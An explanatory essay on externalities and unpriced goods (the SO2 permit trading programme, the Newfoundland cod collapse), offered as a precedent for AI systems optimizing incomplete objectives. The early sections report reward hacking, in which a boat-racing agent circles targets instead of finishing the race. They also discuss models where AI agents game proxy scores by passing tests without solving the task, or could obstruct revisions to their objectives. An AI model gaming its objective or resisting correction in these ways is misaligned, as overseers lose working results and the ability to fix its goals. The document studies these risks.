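# Externalities and unpriced goods as a precedent for AI systems that optimize incomplete objectives

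## Prices as an incomplete objective

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is not reflected in the price. Factory smoke is the usual example. The buyer of the product pays for the fuel, labour and machinery used to make it, but nobody pays for the dirty air. Clean air is an unpriced good, something people value that no market charges for. Fish in the open sea and a stable climate have also been unpriced goods for most of modern history. Economists have written about such goods for more than a century, and most of the goods they describe have declined, though some have been rescued.

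Some writers on the risks of advanced AI treat this record as a precedent. Prices direct much human effort in a market economy, but they leave out some things people care about. The objective that designers write down for an AI system or train into it may also leave such things out. If markets have run down whatever had no price, a capable AI system might run down whatever its objective omits.

### What a price does

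In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) explained what prices accomplish by supposing that tin becomes scarce, either because a mine has closed or because someone has found a profitable new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know which of the two things happened, or where. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so people making quite different products also adjust. Tens of thousands of people end up economizing on tin without anyone having ordered it, and perhaps only a handful of them know the cause. Hayek argued that the relevant facts are scattered among too many people for any planner to collect, and that a price condenses the part that matters into one number.

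This depends on somebody being able to charge for tin. Nobody can charge for the air above a town, so no price goes up when it gets dirtier. A factory owner who follows every price carefully still has no reason to burn less coal.

In the 1950s, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu showed that voluntary trade leads to a Pareto efficient outcome if markets are complete and perfectly competitive. Economists call this result the first welfare theorem. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no rearrangement could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes markets as complete when people can make every possible trade at a price, including trades in future goods and in effects on third parties. Perfect competition requires that there are no transaction costs, no private information and no buyers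 or sellers with market power.

Markets are complete only if everything people value can be traded. A family living under a chimney would have to be able to buy cleaner air from the factory, and there would have to be a market for next decade's air as well. No real economy comes close, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield remark that most of economics is about how real markets fall short of completeness. They give fair treatment and caring for one's own children as examples of things people value that can't be fully traded. Even where the theorem holds, its guarantee is narrow, because the outcome weights people's wishes by what they owned at the start, and the wishes of someone who owned very little get very little weight.

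### Goods that prices leave out

Helbling's *Externalities*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, describes the problem as a gap between private and social cost. Suppose a factory spends £8 making a chair and sells it for £10 to a buyer who values it at £10, while smoke from the factory does £5 of harm to the neighbours. The owner makes the chair because he counts only the £8, but the cost to society is £13, which is more than the chair is worth. Markets therefore produce too much of the goods whose production harms outsiders. The gap can also run the other way. Firms do too little research because a firm that pays for it adds to knowledge that other firms use for free. The two classic remedies, a tax on the harm and a bargain between the parties, both attach a price to what the market leaves out.

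Whether anyone can charge for a good depends largely on how hard it is to keep people from using it and how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom sorted goods by these two properties in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). Food and clothing are easy to withhold, and a meal that one person eats is gone for everybody else. Markets handle goods like these well.

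A public good is something that nobody can stop others from using, and one person's use leaves no less of it for anyone else. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of public radio. You can listen whether or not you donate, and your listening takes nothing from other listeners. When the audience is large, a single donation makes no real difference to the station, so a purely self-interested listener doesn't donate. If every listener reasons this way, the station gets worse or goes off the air.

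It is just as hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, but each user leaves less for the others. When one angler takes a trout home from a lake, for example, no other angler can catch it. Whether a resource is a public good or a common-pool resource can depend on how people use it. Helbling calls the atmosphere a public good, while Ostrom lists it among the common-pool resources. Both are reasonable, because breathing the air doesn't deplete it, but releasing smoke or carbon dioxide into it uses up its limited capacity to absorb waste.

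Under open access, anyone may use a resource and nobody can limit how much people take in total. A lake where any stranger may fish is under open access. If a village owns the lake and sets a season and a catch limit, the lake is still a common-pool resource but is no longer under open access. In the standard economic model of a fishery, which H. Scott Gordon and Milner Schaefer developed in the 1950s, open access leads to more fishing than would give the largest sustainable catch, and the most profitable level of fishing is lower still. Each fisher counts the cost of running a boat but ignores the losses that a smaller stock causes everyone else.

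An unpriced good can last if something else limits its use. The ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons" argued that herders who share a pasture will keep adding animals until they ruin it. Researchers who had studied actual commons replied, as Dietz and colleagues recount, that Hardin had confused common property with open access, where no rules limit use. The anthropologist Robert Netting found that villagers in the Swiss Alps had maintained communal property for centuries without overusing it. Some governments sided with Hardin, nationalized forests and inshore fisheries, and made things worse. They outlawed the local rules that had limited use but lacked the staff to enforce their own, which left the resources under open access in practice. Any lesson for AI drawn from unpriced goods therefore has to account for both the missing price and the absence of other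 limits on use.

### Contracts and reward functions

The comparison with AI came from work on contracts. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, designers specify a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation. Researchers at OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race. The designers wanted a good racer, and points were their proxy objective, the measurable goal a system is given in place of everything its principal values. The principal is the person or group the system is supposed to act for. Finishing the race was an omitted value, something the principal cared about that the proxy objective left out.

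Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function resembles an incomplete contract. A complete contract would fix what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world, but people rarely manage to write one. They cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may look complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Designers of AI systems have similar problems. They overlook side effects or decide against more engineering work, and sometimes they want behaviour that no known technique can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and therefore something to plan around, as economists plan around incomplete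 contracts.

In 1991 the contract theorists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. They showed that strong rewards for one task can draw effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, deliberately weakening the incentive on the part it can measure. Unpriced goods create a very similar problem, since a factory that earns money from chairs and nothing from clean air has much the same incentives as the teacher.

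The comparison is looser in some places. If you hire a person to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, the person walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Courts, reputation and embarrassment fill the gap in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these constraints and will ignore the vase. Human agents also have interests of their own, whereas an AI system's goal comes from its designers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this second difference is smaller than it looks, because a system running on a reward that departs from what its designers want is in conflict with them anyway. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) still treats a badly or incompletely defined AI objective as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem.

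### A model of an omitted value

Incomplete objectives are common, and most do little harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when the harm becomes large. Their model has a human principal who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The principal gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy step by step until it reaches its maximum.

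Their first result is that if this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. As long as some clean air is left, giving up a little of it frees resources for something the proxy counts, so the robot continues. This happens because the attributes share resources. If clean air and goods drew on entirely separate supplies, a robot maximizing goods would gain nothing by reducing clean air.

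An omitted attribute reaching its floor need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their main theorem gives the conditions for one. Roughly, the world must become either impossible or undesirable when pushed far enough in any direction, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. The principal then ends up worse off than at the start, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if the floor is low enough. Choosing different attributes for the proxy or using a better optimization method does not prevent this.

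Their example is a content recommender whose attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Two attributes are enough to show the mechanism. Let *g* be the amount of goods and *a* the amount of clean air, neither of which can be negative. Welfare is *g* + *a*, and the shared limit is that *g*² + *a*² cannot exceed 100. Society starts at the limit, with 6 units of goods and 8 of clean air (36 + 64 = 100). An optimizer whose objective contains only *g* then takes over.

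| Goods (*g*) | Clean air (*a*) | Welfare (*g* + *a*) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 11.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the optimizer raises welfare, from 14 to about 14.1, because clean air is relatively plentiful and an extra unit of goods uses up only about three quarters of a unit of air. When the amounts of goods and air are equal, the exchange is one for one. After that, the air lost is worth more than the goods gained, so welfare falls. The last tenth of a unit of goods, from 9.9 to 10, uses up all the remaining air. An observer who checked welfare only early on would have concluded that the optimizer was working. One who checked only the proxy, *g*, would never have noticed a problem, because it rises at every step.

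The loss stops at 10 in this example because clean air cannot go below zero. This understates the harm, since a plain sum treats goods as a substitute for air, and people need air however many goods they have. How bad it is to have no clean air matters more than anything else in the calculation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to forbid the robot to change the attributes that its objective leaves out. If goods start at 6 and air at 8, this prevents the loss but also any gain, because the limit has already been reached. If they start at 4 and 8, goods could rise to 6 without harming the air. In practice it is hard to tell a robot to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second remedy is to keep revising the objective. In the example, the principal would watch the rate at which the robot trades air for goods and stop the trade when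 goods reach 7.07. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly relative to the principal's reactions, does not waste resources along the way and does not obstruct the revisions.

The model covers objectives that leave something out, but Neth objected in a 2026 review that an objective can include everything and still be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up the objection and shows that an objective can respond to every attribute and still be catastrophic. In a simpler example from the paper, a railway junction has two trains and four possible switch positions, one of which causes a crash. An agent could agree exactly with its human overseers about the other three positions but rate the crash as the best outcome. It would pass any test that tolerates disagreement on one position in four. This proves that such an objective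 can pass such a test, but doesn't show how often training would produce one. Economics has a similar problem, since a price can be wrong as well as missing.

Economists have also begun to use the parallel. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values the firm's profit but also a proxy score, and it can divert capacity towards raising that score, for example by passing a test without solving the intended problem. Price changes partly counteract this. When agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the useful work that AI still does becomes more profitable at the margin, which draws the agents back towards it. However, diversion in the model also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. That loss cuts profits but not the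 proxy score, so a higher risk makes diversion more attractive. Each investor takes the risk as given, which creates an externality, and under the conditions of the one-sector model firms install more AI capacity than is good for people. With two sectors the result can reverse. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion for now, though this is weak evidence for anything outside the model.

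The damage in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model depends on an objective that stays fixed, but societies have sometimes revised theirs by passing smoke laws or limiting catches. The historical cases therefore need to show whether societies eventually protect the values they omitted, and how much of those values is left by then. They also need to show whether comparing a market to an AI system is valid, since a market consists of many people trading with one another and, on one view, has no objective that could be incomplete.

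## Pigou, Coase and the American market in sulphur dioxide permits

The idea of taxing a harm goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he gave many examples of the gap between private and social cost. Smoke in large towns made people spend more on washing clothes and lighting rooms, and rabbits from land kept for game overran neighbouring farms.

A better contract between buyer and seller won't help, since the injured people are not parties to it. Pigou thought the state could close the gap by subsidizing activities that benefit outsiders and taxing those that harm them. He pointed to the special taxes on alcohol and to Britain's petrol duty, which paid for roads that motorists were wearing out. These taxes roughly approximated a Pigouvian tax in the strict sense, which equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

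Suppose a factory discharges *Q* tonnes of waste a year into a river. One more tonne adds 100 − *Q* to the owner's profit, so the first tonnes are very profitable and the hundredth adds almost nothing. One more tonne also does *Q* of damage to people downstream, because a river copes with a little waste better than with a lot. An owner who pays nothing for the damage carries on until another tonne adds no profit, at 100 tonnes. Adding up the profit and the damage from every tonne gives these totals:

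| Discharge (tonnes) | Owner's profit | Damage downstream | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2,187.5 | 312.5 | 1,875 |
| 50 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 75 | 4,687.5 | 2,812.5 | 1,875 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

At 100 tonnes, the damage equals the profit. The best level is 50 tonnes, where one more tonne would add as much damage as profit. A tax of 50 per tonne gets the owner to stop there, because every tonne after the fiftieth earns less than the tax on it. The owner pays 2,500 in tax and keeps 1,250 in profit. People downstream still suffer 1,250 of damage, and the tax works whether or not the government gives them any of the money.

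To arrive at the figure of 50, the government has to know both the damage and the owner's profits. If it guessed 20, the owner would discharge 80 tonnes and the net gain would be 1,600. If it instead charged the owner for the damage done by each successive tonne, it would need to know only the damage.

### Coase's objection

Forty years after Pigou's book, the British economist Ronald Coase attacked the reasoning behind the tax. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he complained that economists took A to be harming B and asked how to restrain A. He argued that harm is reciprocal, since "to avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A". Cleaning up the river costs the factory owner money, so a sensible policy depends on which of the two harms is worse.

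Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the herd kept at two, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping the third steer. The steer costs the rancher $3 in both cases, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

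Coasean bargaining, a private deal between those who cause a harm and those who suffer it, works the same way on the river. If the owner has the right to discharge, people downstream can pay for a cut from 100 tonnes to 50. The cut costs the owner 1,250 in profit and saves the people downstream 3,750 in damage, so any payment between the two leaves both sides better off. If the people downstream have a right to clean water, the discharge starts at zero and the owner can buy permission for 50 tonnes, which earn the owner 3,750 and cause 1,250 in damage. Both deals end at 50 tonnes, with a joint gain of 2,500.

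This assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. If 10,000 people live downstream, the joint gain of 2,500 comes to 0.25 per person, and the deal fails if taking part costs each of them more than that. It may well fail at a lower cost too, because the river gets cleaner even for those who don't contribute, just as the radio station broadcasts to people who never donate. Without a deal, the law determines how clean the river is as well as who pays. The discharge stays at 100 tonnes if the owner holds the right and at zero if the residents do, and in this example the net gain is zero in both cases.

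Coase accepted that direct regulation might do better than bargaining when smoke affects a vast number of people. He still thought economists were too quick to recommend a tax, because the victims can sometimes avoid the harm more cheaply than the polluter can. Suppose each of the 10,000 residents could make the river water harmless with a filter costing 0.10. Everyone would buy one, since the full discharge does each resident 0.50 of damage. The factory could then run at 100 tonnes, for a net gain of 4,000. If the tax of 50 stayed in force, the net gain would be only 2,750. A defender of Pigou can correctly reply that the right tax drops to zero once the filters are in, because another tonne no longer hurts anybody, but somebody in government has to notice and change the rate.

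Many economists took the case with no transaction costs to be Coase's main result, and George Stigler named it the Coase theorem. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* points out that the four sections leading up to it fill only seven and a half of the article's 44 pages. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) called the theorem a "stepping stone" towards studying economies with transaction costs. He said that government action in those economies could still turn out better than private negotiation, and that economists would have to study what real governments do to find out.

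### Permits for acid rain

A government that doesn't know what tax to set can fix the total amount of pollution instead. Under cap and trade, it issues permits up to that total and lets polluters buy and sell them. Suppose two power stations emit 100 tons each, and the government gives each 50 permits. The first can cut its emissions for $200 a ton, the second for $600. If both had to cut 50 tons, it would cost $40,000. With trading, the first station cuts all 100 of its tons for $20,000 and sells its permits to the second at some price between $200 and $600. Total emissions are the same, at half the cost. As with the cattle, the first station would still do the cutting if the government had shared out the permits differently, as long as trading is cheap. Catch shares in fisheries and some carbon pricing schemes work the same way.

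The United States used tradable permits against acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, largely from coal-fired power stations, react in the atmosphere. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) traces much of the problem to earlier regulation. In the 1970s the federal government set limits on sulphur dioxide in local air, but these did not protect forests and lakes downwind. Utilities met the limits by building more than 400 tall chimneys, many over 500 feet high, and the gas came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away.

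Congress responded in 1990 with amendments to the Clean Air Act, which passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21. The amendments aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. From 1995 the programme covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units, and from 2000 it covered about 3,200 units under a cap of 8.95 million tons. Each permit allowed one ton of emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave most of the permits away, and owners could save unused ones for later years. The agency still holds back 2.8% of permits for a yearly auction, which is supposed to give the market a public price (EPA, 2026). Monitors recorded emissions continuously, and nearly all owners complied with the rules, which imposed a $2,000 penalty for each ton emitted without a permit.

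Officials based the cap on the cost of cutting emissions and on politics rather than on the harm from emissions. Schmalensee and Stavins found that no credible estimates existed of the benefits at different levels, so officials chose roughly the point beyond which further cuts would have become much more expensive. They also wanted a reduction large enough to win over environmental groups and honour a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush. Politics shaped the allocation of free permits too, since they could be given out to win the most support without changing total permitted emissions.

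Sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, from 15.9 to 10.2 million tons, although coal plants generated 25% more electricity. By 2010 they had fallen to 5.1 million. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2024) puts them at 852,000 tons in 2022, 93% below 1995, but several other regulations applied by then.

Even in the early years, the permits were not the only cause of the fall in emissions. Railway deregulation in the late 1970s and early 1980s had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest, and some plants would have switched to it without the programme. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to the railways and two thirds to the programme. A rule ordering every plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust gas, might have kept owners from taking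 advantage of the cheap coal.

Estimates of how much the programme saved compared with more prescriptive rules range from 15% to 90%. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, arrived at a figure near the bottom of that range. They modelled the choices of 761 coal-fired units in 2002 and compared the cost with that of a uniform emission standard that would have produced the same total emissions. Trading saved about $200 million that year in 1995 prices, or 20% of the cost of compliance. Earlier studies had predicted annual savings of between $784 million and $1.92 billion. Chan and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, partly because a single year leaves out the benefit of saving permits for later.

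The estimate of the harm was much further off than the estimate of the savings. In some studies from around 1990, the law's projected benefits roughly equalled its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins give later estimates of $59–116 billion a year in benefits, against costs of $0.5–2 billion. More than 95% of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine sulphate particles, an effect hardly anyone had in mind when the law passed. The forests and lakes gained relatively little, because acidified ecosystems recover slowly. By these figures the cap was far too loose, but the law gave EPA no power to tighten it.

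### Where the pollution went

A permit allowed a plant to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide, whether the plant was in a sparsely populated area or upwind of a city. Plants in the West could cut emissions cheaply because they were close to low-sulphur coal, so they tended to sell permits. The buyers were mostly in the Midwest and East, where many more people live.

Chan and colleagues estimated the effect on health by comparing actual emissions in 2002 with a scenario in which every plant kept to its own allocation, plus any saved permits it used that year. Total emissions were 10.2 million tons in both cases, but with trading the estimated damage to health was $2.1 billion (1.8%) higher, with 386 more deaths from the pollution. The $2.1 billion figure values a life at $6 million and falls to $750 million if that value is $2 million, but trading increased the damage in every version they tried.

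Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $200 million saving from the $2.1 billion and concluding that trading did more harm than good, because the saving covers only the 761 units and the damage covers every plant in the programme. Those 761 units did slightly less harm under trading than under the uniform standard, by $170 million and 25 deaths. The better lesson is that Congress could have required more permits for a ton emitted near a city than for a ton emitted in a desert, since by Pigou's reasoning the ton near the city should cost more.

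### The end of the market

Since EPA couldn't tighten the cap under the 1990 law, President George W. Bush asked Congress to do so in 2002. The bill died in committee in March 2005. EPA then issued a regulation that made plants in many eastern states surrender three permits instead of one for each ton they emitted. Permits sold for $273 at the 2004 auction and $703 a year later. Hurricanes and railway failures pushed the price up further, and it passed $1,200 before the end of 2005.

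North Carolina, several other states and some utilities sued. The states argued that unrestricted trading across state lines was inconsistent with the Clean Air Act, which requires each state to keep its emissions from spoiling another state's air. In July 2008 a federal appeals court agreed and struck the regulation down. The price of a permit fell from $315 to $115 that day. EPA completed a replacement in 2011 that set limits state by state and allowed very little trading between states. A plant now had to meet its state's limit no matter how many federal permits it owned, so the permits became nearly worthless. They sold for 56 cents at the 2012 auction and for four cents at EPA's *2023 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2023). Owners had always run some risk of this. Joskow and Schmalensee point out that the permits are technically not property rights, because Congress can change their number.

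The air kept getting cleaner under the newer rules, at least until recently. Reilly (2026) reported in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* that sulphur dioxide from coal plants rose by 18% in 2025, from 597,000 to 705,000 tons, as coal-fired generation grew by 13%. EPA replied that one year's figures are weak evidence against a long decline. But the old cap is more than ten times current emissions, so it does not limit them, and EPA's 2026 allowance auction attracted no bids (*2026 SO2 Allowance Auction*, 2026).

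A tax requires a measured harm and an authority that can charge for it, while bargaining requires clear rights and parties who can identify one another and meet with little effort or expense. The sulphur programme could operate despite a badly mistaken estimate of the harm because Congress had power over every plant and EPA could measure each plant's emissions. The people who breathed the particles had much less influence. Anyone may bid at EPA's auctions, so residents around Pittsburgh or Baltimore, where trading added some of the greatest damage, could in principle have bought permits and left them unused. But they would first have had to find one another and agree on who should pay, as would the 10,000 people on the river.

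## The collapse of Newfoundland's cod

Northern cod, the Atlantic cod that live off eastern Newfoundland and southern Labrador, once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. In 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery because so few fish remained. Cod had a price only once they were landed, so nobody paid for taking them from the sea or for losing the young they would have produced.

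### Fishing under open access

The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon came to the subject by surveying Prince Edward Island's fishing industry in 1951. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) recount in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* that lobster landings there had not risen in years, although the number of fishermen and traps had grown substantially.

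In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) blamed overfishing on the fact that fishing grounds yield no rent. Rent here means the value of a catch minus the cost of boats, fuel and crews, counted at what they could earn elsewhere. The owner of good farmland collects its rent, and so has a reason to turn away workers who would add less to the harvest than they cost. Nobody owns a fishing ground, so boats keep arriving until fishing pays no better than other work.

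Three years later, the biologist Milner Schaefer added a fuller account of fish populations to the argument. In the version in *Bioeconomic Models*, part of a manual from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a stock of *B* kilotonnes (thousand tonnes, or kt) grows each year by *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*), where *r* is the growth rate when fish are scarce and *K* is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the sea can support. The stock grows slowly when there are few fish to breed and when it is close to *K*. The yearly catch is *qEB*, where *E* is the fishing effort and *q*, the catchability, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes.

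Suppose the growth rate is 0.4, the carrying capacity is 1,000 kilotonnes (kt) and catchability is 0.01. Fish sell for $1 million per kt, and a unit of effort costs $2 million a year. The stock holds steady when growth equals the catch, which happens at *B* = 1,000 − 25*E*. Each extra unit of effort lowers the stock by 25 kt in the long run.

| Effort (units) | Stock (kt) | Yearly catch (kt) | Cost ($ million) | Profit ($ million) |
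|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 16 | 600 | 96 | 32 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 24 | 400 | 96 | 48 | 48 |
| 32 | 200 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

A sole owner would stop at 16 units, keep 600 kt of fish in the sea and earn $64 million a year. If anyone may fish, somebody will add a seventeenth unit. The stock then settles at 575 kt, and the newcomer catches 5.75 kt, for a profit of $3.75 million. The other 16 units each catch 0.25 kt less, or 4 kt altogether, so the total catch rises by only 1.75 kt. That is worth less than the $2 million the extra unit costs, but the newcomer ignores the missing 4 kt because other people lose it. Effort keeps growing until there are 32 units, when each one catches 2 kt and just breaks even, which is how Gordon explained why fishermen are not wealthy. The fleet then lands 64 kt a year, which 8 units could have caught from a stock four times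 as large.

When tin becomes scarce, its higher price makes people use less of it. A higher price for cod also discourages buyers, but under open access it attracts more boats. If the price in the example doubles, a boat can cover its costs with half the catch, and the stock falls from 200 kt to 100 kt.

Better technology has a similar effect. If new sonar and nets double catchability to 0.02, the open-access stock again falls to 100 kt, and the yearly catch drops from 64 kt to 36 kt. A sole owner with the same equipment would keep the stock at 550 kt and see profit rise from $64 million to $81 million. Under open access, each unit of effort still catches 2 kt because the doubled catchability offsets the halved stock, so the catch per boat would not reveal the decline.

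In the model, open access never wipes out a stock completely, because fishers stop when fish become too scarce to pay for the trip. FAO points out that this is true only if enough fish remain to sustain the stock. The model also holds carrying capacity constant, which turned out to be a poor assumption off Newfoundland.

Ownership doesn't always prevent overfishing either. The economist Anthony Scott showed in 1955 that an owner who cares only about the current season fishes as hard as an open-access fleet, a result that the North American Association of Fisheries Economists celebrated in its *Tribute to Anthony Scott* (2005). With 600 kt of fish in the water, another unit of effort catches about 6 kt this year for $2 million, but most of the damage comes in later years, so only an owner who expects to be fishing then has a reason to hold back.

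The herders in Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) have the same incentive as Gordon's fishermen. Each herder keeps all the proceeds from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) noted that economists usually credit this theory to Gordon and Scott, whom Hardin does not mention.

Hardin was mainly worried about human population and wanted to end what he called the freedom to breed. *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’* (Karpoff, 2021) argues that this led him to the wrong diagnosis. Hardin blamed individual freedom in a world of limited size, whereas Gordon and Scott blamed the lack of any right to keep others out. Two competing boats are enough to start wasting a fishery's value. Karpoff found the same point in a 1919 report on Alaska by two American government biologists, who wrote that whatever fish a cannery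 owner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans". If the problem is the lack of a right to exclude others, measures such as catch shares or the kind of local rules Ostrom studied can save a fishery without reducing demand for fish.

### Canada takes control

The cod fishery was close to open access until 1977. European factory trawlers arrived in the 1960s, and the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, about three times the yearly average of the 1950s, according to the website Sustainable Fisheries UW. In *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000) put the historic stock at 2.5 to 3.5 million tonnes and thought it could sustain a yearly catch of about 10%. By those figures, the 1968 catch was more than twice what the stock could sustain. In 1978 the fleets landed only 138,500 tonnes.

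In 1977 Canada extended its control over fishing to 200 miles from shore, which put most of the cod under one government. Canada could now limit the total catch, as Gordon's sole owner would, and it set yearly quotas with a target of about 18% of the harvestable fish. The stock grew again for a while in the 1980s, but the final collapse came while Canada was managing the fishery.

Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, trace part of the failure to how officials handled doubts about the size of the stock. Government scientists estimated it from research surveys and the catch rates of commercial trawlers. By 1986, the catch rates suggested that the stock had grown since 1983, while the surveys suggested that it had shrunk. George Winters, a government scientist, argued that his colleagues had overestimated the stock since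 1977 because they relied too heavily on the trawlers' catch rates. Inshore fishermen had been complaining of poor catches. Other government scientists blamed cold water, but Winters found that inshore catches fell when offshore trawlers took a larger share of the stock.

The department's scientific committee accepted much of this. It agreed that past estimates had been too high, and its revised figures implied that fishing had been roughly double the target. It then said the uncertainty was not unusual for cod and repeated its earlier figures showing growth. That autumn's survey found an extraordinary number of fish. The stock could not have grown so much in a year, but the scientists included the result in their 1987 assessment. Hutchings and colleagues suspect this is why the department let the matter drop.

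Caution about the 1991 quota weakened between the scientists and the minister. In 1990 the scientific committee listed options of 100,000, 150,000 and 170,000 tonnes. The lowest matched the target, but the committee also advised that there was no need to reach the target in 1991. A second committee, of industry and government representatives, therefore dropped the lowest option and considered 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000 tonnes, the last of which would have left the quota unchanged. The minister chose 190,000 tonnes.

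On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government announced a moratorium on commercial fishing for northern cod. The spawning stock had shrunk nearly a hundredfold, and about 30,000 people lost their work in the largest industrial closure in the country's history. Officials expected the closure to last two years and planned income support for that long, but it lasted 32. They forecast that the spawning stock would grow more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes, which meant more than doubling every year. Estimates of its growth rate in the scientific literature ranged from 9% to 19% a year.

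Ending open access gave Canada the power to protect the cod, but using that power well required knowing roughly how many cod there were. Nobody can count the fish in the sea the way American regulators could monitor every chimney. Trawler catch rates are an especially poor substitute for a count, because a skilled crew with good equipment can keep filling its nets as the stock shrinks.

### Overfishing or cold water

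Scientists still disagree about how much fishing contributed to the collapse. The late 1980s and early 1990s were among the coldest years on record in Newfoundland waters, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Some people also blame seals, although Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of NAFO Divs. 2J3KL* found that seals were not a significant influence between 1985 and 2007.

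Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested the theory that too few young cod had been joining the stock. In six Canadian cod stocks, they compared the young fish that should have supplied the spawning stock at the time of the collapse with earlier groups and found no drop in numbers. Their method would almost certainly have detected an overall fall of 20%. Young cod also died at higher rates when adults did, as one would expect if crews were discarding small fish without reporting them.

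Rose and colleagues accept that decades of overfishing caused a severe decline, but they think the environment contributed to the final collapse. They think cold water, the loss of capelin and the long-term effects of fishing on the cod's behaviour drove the remaining fish south, where Canadian and foreign fleets could catch them more easily. Hutchings and the biologist Ransom Myers had argued that the cod only appeared to move because trawlers emptied the northern grounds first. Rose and colleagues replied that the distribution had changed even where nobody was fishing. About 450,000 tonnes of cod had turned up in the south, at four times the densities of the 1980s. Cod caught there also resembled northern fish, with more vertebrae than usual for the area and a greater ability to make the natural antifreeze that protects cod in icy water. If they are right, the cold did some of its damage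 by exposing the cod to more fishing.

The government's latest estimates suggest that natural causes played a large part in the collapse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. At a continuous rate of 0.4, about a third of the fish would die in a year without any fishing, and at 2.5 more than 90% would. The stock reached its lowest point in 1995, three years after the moratorium began, though foreign boats could still fish its southern edge outside Canadian waters.

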